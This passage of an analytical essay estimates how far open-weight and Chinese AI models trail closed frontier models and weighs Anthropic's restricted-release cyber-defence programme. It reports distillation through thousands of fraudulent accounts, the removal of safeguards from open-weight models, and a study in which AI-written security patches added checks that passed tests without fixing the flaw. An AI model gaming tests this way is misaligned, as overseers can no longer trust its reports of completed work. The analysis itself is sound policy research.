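The 1958 forecast estimated what the Soviets could build, but people treated it as a forecast of what they would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. Self-interest also played a part, as it had with the atomic bomb. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates.

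Fear of a missile gap helped justify a large American build-up, which continued after the gap turned out not to exist. By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Underrating a rival can leave a country unprepared when its lead ends, while overrating one can lead it to build weapons against a rival that is building few. Direct observation corrected both errors, first through debris from the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and then through the satellite photographs.

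### What lengthens or shortens a lead?

None of these conditions is a law, and the evidence for several of them comes from cases that people picked because the lead was unusually long. A lead tends to last longer when:

- **Much of the skill is tacit.** Some of Mansfield's products were as expensive to copy as to invent for this reason, and turbine blades are still hard to make for anyone who has only seen the finished part.
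- **A rival has to reproduce a whole system.** The Soviets matched the laser-guided bomb decades before Russia could strike accurately at long range.
- **The follower has to reorganise.** Britain had the first true carrier but lost its lead to navies that controlled their own aircraft.
- **The leader keeps improving.** Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which stayed ahead in memory chips by putting the profits from each generation into the next.
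- **The target doesn't know it is exposed.** Crypto AG's customers had no reason to replace machines they trusted.

It tends to be shorter when:

- **Rivals start early.** In the calculation from Mansfield's averages, a rival that starts 18 months after the innovator loses no time at all.
- **The product gives away the method.** Drugs and early jet engines were both easy to copy once a rival had a sample.
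- **Somebody else is willing to sell it.** Most of the countries with armed drones never had to develop their own.
- **A cheaper substitute is good enough.** Chinese chipmakers have used older lithography machines for some of the work that others do with ASML's newest ones.

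## How long are the leads in AI, and what wears them down?

On most public tests, the best AI models that anyone can download are three to six months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through services their makers control. Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to 2025. These leads are far shorter than the American leads in stealth aircraft and jet engines, but the followers have stayed close behind for years without taking the lead.

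### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model so far. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the index.

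That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The difference is well within the margin of error, so Kimi has probably caught up under the 5% rule, but it is at least five months behind under the stricter one.

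For its comparison of countries, Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. By that rule, Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind. The longest gap was with OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. No Chinese model beat it until May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI's two averages, four months and seven, mostly describe the same group of labs. Much of the difference between the averages probably comes from the rule for ties, and some from the different periods they cover.

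In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used another index to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so measuring on launch days gives a lower figure than averaging over the year. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

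Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
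| Epoch AI | open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
| Mozilla | open and closed models, by task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | open and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

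### Private tests and unreleased models

Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions outsiders can't see, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, and the questions can also get into its training data by accident. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models do more of this, so its own figure probably understates the gap. But the private figure may be a little too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run a model slightly worse than its maker would.

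The size of the lead also depends on the test. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Mozilla found a clearer lead for closed models in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

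All these measurements start the clock when a lab releases a model. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released a version in April 2025, and Epoch AI counts from April. Counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag behind o3, although the two versions may not have been equally good. In general,

lead between labs = lag between releases + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

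If the leader uses a model internally for five months before releasing it and the follower waits only one month, a four-month lag between releases means the leader is eight months ahead. Outsiders rarely know either waiting time. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in current encryption in 2026 suggest that the leaders' waiting time can be important. But somebody worried about criminals running an AI model on their own machines should look at the lag between releases, because criminals can get the model when it is released.

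### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap is much smaller than it was in 2023, but it has held roughly steady on public tests since early 2025. On private tests it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Raschka's figures for the lag at launch go up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, too small a change to mean much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (January 2026) finds that the capability gap roughly halved over its sample, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, but it predates the most recent models.

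News reports give a more dramatic picture, partly because many of them use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the figure at about 3%. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

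These reports may not contradict each other. A percentage gap can shrink just because both models approach full marks. If the leader goes from 75 to 95 on a test and the follower from 60 to 90, the gap falls from 20% to about 5% of the leader's score, even if the follower is still the same number of months behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. The paper identifies three such eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out tasks. In each later era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This pattern rests on only three eras and depends on which model one chooses as the start of each. It also doesn't mean open models will overtake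 closed ones, because by the time they match the first model of an era, the closed labs have released better ones.

### How everyone can gain while the leader stays ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how a capability can spread to many people without the leader losing its lead, an idea they adapted from earlier work on training data by Tucker and colleagues. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips improve and better algorithms need fewer calculations. The cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

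When training gets cheaper, more people can afford any given capability (the **access effect**), and everyone, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money (the **performance effect**).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Suppose the cost falls at that rate, and that a leading lab spends $1 billion on training, a smaller company $100 million and a university group $1 million. The leading lab has just trained the first model with some dangerous capability.

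| Years later | Cost of a model with that capability | What the leader's $1 billion buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $167 million | $6 billion |
| 2 | $28 million | $36 billion |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $216 billion |
| 4 | $0.8 million | $1.3 trillion |

The smaller company can train such a model during the second year and the university group during the fourth. By then the leader has a far better model. For budgets that stay the same,

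lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For the smaller company, this gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 6 years, or about 15 months. The lag would be longer if the leader's budget grew faster than the follower's, as has usually happened, or if the leader kept its better algorithms secret.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The formula would put each of them more than 15 months behind, but the best Chinese models have usually been closer than that. One reason may be that a leader uses much of its compute to serve customers and to try ideas that fail. A follower that knows what worked can skip many of those failures.

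Pilz and colleagues add that a leader loses its performance advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves performance and anyone can match the best system.

### Papers, people and copied answers

Published research used to be the easiest way to learn what worked. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then better training methods were spreading mainly through employees changing companies.

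Chinese labs now publish much of what American labs keep secret. Some people in the industry told the newsletter writer aiproem that DeepSeek's open releases give other Chinese labs a strong starting model, so they only have to do the later stages of training (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). Several prominent American companies have also built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

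Some Chinese progress is original. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of a text are relevant to each other, and this takes a lot of computation when the text is long. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst who said that Chinese labs found ways to cut these calculations about tenfold because American export controls had left them short of chips. The controls probably slowed these labs overall, but they also gave them a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

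Distillation is the most disputed route. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves the follower from working out for itself how to get a model to reason or write software well. The stronger model's owner can ban this, but it can't easily tell a follower's questions from an ordinary customer's, and the follower can spread them over thousands of accounts.

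In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Just Security reports. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The agencies called it "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

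Nobody has published a good measurement of how much Chinese models gained from distillation. Even at 5,000 words each, 16 million exchanges would come to 80 billion words, a small fraction of the trillions that a lab uses for basic training. But a fairly small number of good examples can make a big difference in later training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. The American labs also have an interest in blaming distillation, because they want tighter rules against it.

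*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives a small reason to doubt that copying explains most of the catching up. It finds that developers improve most where their own previous model was weak and, after accounting for that weakness, no evidence that they improve more where a rival is strong. If developers were mainly copying the leader, we would expect a stronger rival to help them. But the paper uses observational data and can't identify the cause, and distillation could still matter a lot for a few companies.

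In Gan's model, a follower that relies on copying will slow down if the leader stops, so it matters how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and researchers who return from America.

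Theft could end a lead much faster. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Trade secrets take work to use, but a thief who copied a model's parameters would have the whole model at once and would need only enough chips to run it. The leader would then be ahead only by whatever it had trained since the theft.

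### The same discovery from two labs

Better security does not prevent independent discovery. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which n switches must be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition gives a required position for three switches and holds if at least one of them is in that position. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a quadrillion for 50 switches. Cleverer methods were already faster, but under the hypothesis the time for the hardest puzzles must still grow like 2 to the power of cn, for some fixed number c above zero. The labs found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists.

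OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which dates the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. Researchers had worked with the hypothesis for more than two decades before the two labs overturned it in the same month. Other people posted simpler proofs within days of the result becoming public, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

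If either lab had tried to keep the method secret, its exclusive edge over the other would probably have lasted weeks, compared with years for GCHQ's edge in public-key cryptography. But as with the weaknesses in encryption, the two labs have similar models, so the case is weak evidence about labs with much worse models.

Even a rumour about which approach works can save a rival a great deal of searching, and it can be hard to tell independent discovery from a hint. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof,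 made with a lot of help from AI, for the case without the outside force that OpenAI's proof used.

### Chips, money and models kept in-house

The United States has 74% of the world's AI compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing single sites doesn't measure the total gap, because a country can spread its chips over many sites.

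It's less clear how much compute a follower needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The largest of those Claude models may therefore have used up to 17 times as much compute as Kimi, a big gap but one that a well-funded Chinese lab could close.

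Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs find better algorithms by running many experiments, and experiments need chips. If that is right, a chip shortage holds back a lab looking for new methods more than one copying a known method. China could then stay close behind without being able to take the lead, which fits the record so far.

Leaders also have more money. According to Cloutier and colleagues, coding and agent work raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year, which can pay for more chips and staff. Cheap open models threaten that income even while they are behind, because customers have little reason to pay for a better model on tasks that a cheaper one handles well enough. A cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures AI use, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably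 well", at a fifth of the price of American models.

A lab can protect its lead by using its best model only for its own research, though it then gives up sales of that model. Rivals can't query the model to distil it, and they may not know which methods it has shown to work. Whether research with such models could make a lead grow by itself depends on how far AI can improve AI.

### Predictions that went too far

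In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The researcher argued that volunteers were improving Meta's open LLaMA models so quickly that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, and that people would not pay for restricted models if free ones were about as good. Open models did get close, as the researcher predicted, but more than three years later the closed models are still ahead, and customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for them.

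Pilz and colleagues made a better prediction the same year, that capabilities would spread to more and more developers while the biggest spenders stayed ahead. This is roughly what happened. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The gap shrank a lot but never closed.

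DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 convinced many people that the American lead was over and that AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Amodei replied that month that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months old, at a lower cost. R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after only four months. But Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, and it took until the summer of 2026 for open models to handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

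People who expected the lead to vanish seem to have extrapolated from the latest open release, which always comes out when the gap is smallest. The recent record also gives little support to those who expect the lead to grow. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in 2028, which would be roughly two to three times the average since 2023. Chinese models have not been 12 months behind on Epoch AI's index since they passed GPT-4.

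## What can defenders do with a head start of a few months?

A lab can make good use of an edge that will last only a few months. If its new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the lab can give it to the people who maintain important software before attackers have anything similar. The maintainers can use this head start to fix flaws. The case for a head start assumes that others will soon find the same flaws, whereas the NSA's NOBUS rule let the agency keep a flaw secret if it thought nobody else would find it.

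### Delaying a capability or denying it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models. During this time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from such people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building safeguards into models. Toner objects that any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot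 of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise argues that nuclear controls were enormously costly, and were somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

Toner still supports some delay, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because people can start preparing before the capability arrives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for this kind of preparation alongside limits on what AI models can do. But Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once.

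### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start on 7 April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

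By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

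On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, but also hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The two are compatible because a fixed flaw usually stays fixed after the head start ends, although programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

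A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved users and Fable 5, a version that blocks risky security work, to everyone else. The US government later ordered a suspension of all access to both models, but by August Anthropic was widening access again. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but couldn't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million of free use to groups securing open-source software. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access in October.

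### Did early access help?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and after the launch. None of the Chinese firms could have had early access, because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. They did have Chinese AI models, so the comparison measures what access to Mythos Preview added to the tools other firms had.

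The firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month each on top of their earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, which suggests the firms weren't just publishing old reports.

Mosk also compared them with 26 large firms from outside China. The increase relative to this group was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. This comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so it missed much of the rise, which came later. Still, it leaves some doubt about the size of the effect.

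The extra flaws did not noticeably slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported to software makers by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys them from researchers. The firms with access fixed these about as fast as before or faster, and a slowdown of more than 13% is unlikely. The makers of Linux distributions also passed on fixes as quickly as before.

It's harder to tell whether attacks fell. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms disclose 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9% without any drop in attacks. Mosk calls this dilution. The firms found flaws that attackers weren't using, which is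 good, but there is no evidence yet that they beat attackers to flaws the attackers would have used. Such an effect could take longer than six months to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before April.

Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese firms. So some of the benefit probably spread to companies outside the project.

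The partners' exclusive access to the model may not fully explain how many flaws they found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but not clearly much better at finding them. The partners may have found more because they had $100 million of free use and put more effort into looking. Several AI scanners had already checked the widely used program curl, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. If Epoch AI is right, keeping the model from the public may have hindered attackers more than early access helped defenders. Companies outside the project could also have done much of the same work with models already on sale.

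### Many reports, few fixes

The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger where Anthropic lists the flaws it has found in open-source software. In early November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded just 15 more fixes.

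The comparison between 217 and 37,966 is a little unfair, because nobody has checked most of the findings. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A fairer comparison counts only flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The same review, covered in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about but had not fixed. By this measure, they had fixed about 4%.

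The real share of flaws patched is probably higher than 4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in September, when the ledger had only 202. But even if the share were twice as high, at 8%, it would be low after seven months.

VulnCheck and Mosk reached such different conclusions partly because they looked at different software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger doesn't include flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products. Those companies pay people to fix flaws, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. By contrast, companies scanning their own code with a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

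Large companies may have a backlog too. Firms usually wait until they have a fix before disclosing a flaw, so Mosk's data mostly leaves out unfixed flaws. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to disclose the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first few weeks. The comparison is rough because about 50 organisations found the 10,000 and the 470 includes minor flaws.

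Maintainers also have to work out which reports matter. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

AI can also write fixes, but people still have to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

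### How long is the head start?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. It did so because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind.

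Other measurements are similar. Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the newest version of Z.ai's model, which is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability.

These figures don't mean that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview within seven months. AISI has tested Mythos Preview, but it calculates the gap from the older closed models that an open-weight model has already matched. Every model that GLM-5.2 matched was available to the public. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict when open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

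Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If closed models had kept to the trend, they would have reached that level around November 2026. Open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the trend would get there between March and June 2027, or 11 to 14 months after the launch of Glasswing. An open-weight lab could also jump ahead of the trend, which would shorten the head start.

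### GLM-5.3 and "Black October"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the head start ended much sooner. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures", and that little had changed in the month or more since its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April.

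Epoch AI's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was not quite as good as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by around early September, and six to seven months earlier, in February or March, the best publicly available models were weaker than Mythos Preview.

A wave of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a code development platform. People called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but said he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was too mild for anyone who hadn't already expected a turbulent period, but he still expected companies to get through it with a lot of expensive work.

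Lambert's argument has a gap because GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Glasswing began, when large companies had already fixed many of their flaws. A quiet September therefore doesn't show what the same capability would have done in April, when those flaws were still open.

Black October is also weak evidence for the other side, because a rise in published flaws is different from a rise in attacks. Many of the flaws may have become public because defenders found them. According to VulnCheck's Garrity on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), the number of published flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026 while the number that attackers exploited did not, though that was before GLM-5.3.

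News reports also linked the wave to a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Trail of Bits, a security company, writes that Binance's first account blamed a compromised employee laptop, although its later reports described a wider breach. It is too early to count the theft as an effect of open-weight models.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI, who thinks attackers gain more because they adapt faster. For example, a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

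### Finding, fixing and installing

A head start protects people only if three steps fit inside it: defenders find a flaw, fix it, and get users to install the fix. For a single flaw at a large company, the times might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws in the first few weeks | 1 month |
| Fix | Before the launch, firms in the project typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative | 3½ months |
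| Install | Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a fix before publishing details | 1½ months |

The three steps add up to about six months. They would fit within a head start of 11 to 14 months and just barely within one of seven, but not within one of four or five. Anthropic gave a much shorter average time for fixing serious open-source flaws, two weeks. But when it gave that figure in May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably left out the flaws that were slower to fix.

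The bigger problem is the queue. If N flaws are waiting and people can deal with c of them a month, then

months to clear the queue = N / c

Anthropic and its contractors reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months, or 1,000 a month. At that rate, the other 23,000 would take almost two years to review, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more. A model that is better at finding flaws would add to this backlog without doing much to help people clear it faster. Money for reviewers and maintainers may therefore do more for open-source software now than a longer head start would.

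Defenders don't need to fix every flaw, because attackers use only a small share of them, but it is hard to know which to fix first. A widely used scoring system rated the extra flaws in Mosk's data as just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, yet Mosk found no sign that attackers used them.

Installation is the least visible step; Mosk could see when companies released fixes, but not when customers installed them. WannaCry spread so widely partly because many people had not installed an available fix. AI makes such delays more dangerous because a published fix helps attackers locate the flaw, and Epoch AI reported in October that AI can turn published fixes into working attacks before users receive the update.

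Organisations can reduce their risk without waiting for fixes. Anthropic recommends basic measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and detailed logs that help people notice a break-in. Toner also suggests plans for recovering from large attacks. These measures help even against flaws that nobody has found yet. But many organisations were starting from a weak position. In a 2026 joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security bodies warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

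### Who gets left out?

A lab that restricts a model has to decide whom to trust. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for its own restricted models. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

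Each new user is also another possible source of a leak, so a lab can't easily protect everyone and keep the model exclusive. Anthropic's August arrangement partly avoids this problem by giving customers the results of a scan but no direct access to the model. But a small hospital with old equipment may not know that the service exists or have people who can act on the results.

Chinese and Russian companies could not join at any stage, which also affects people elsewhere who use their products. Home router makers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK account for many of the Chinese flaws in Mosk's data. Attackers often take over such routers to build large networks of infected machines, which they can use against anyone, including companies in Project Glasswing. Flaws in widely exported routers are therefore a problem for everyone, though American officials may see slower repairs in China as an advantage.

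### Would the same approach work in biology?

A software company can use the same model as an attacker to find the same flaw and send a fix to millions of computers, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. An AI model that helps a scientist understand a dangerous virus may also help with a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Even with enormous funding, Western regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited months longer for a dose.

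Toner's suggestions for biology therefore rely much less on giving defenders a model early. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. She stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity and offers these as examples.

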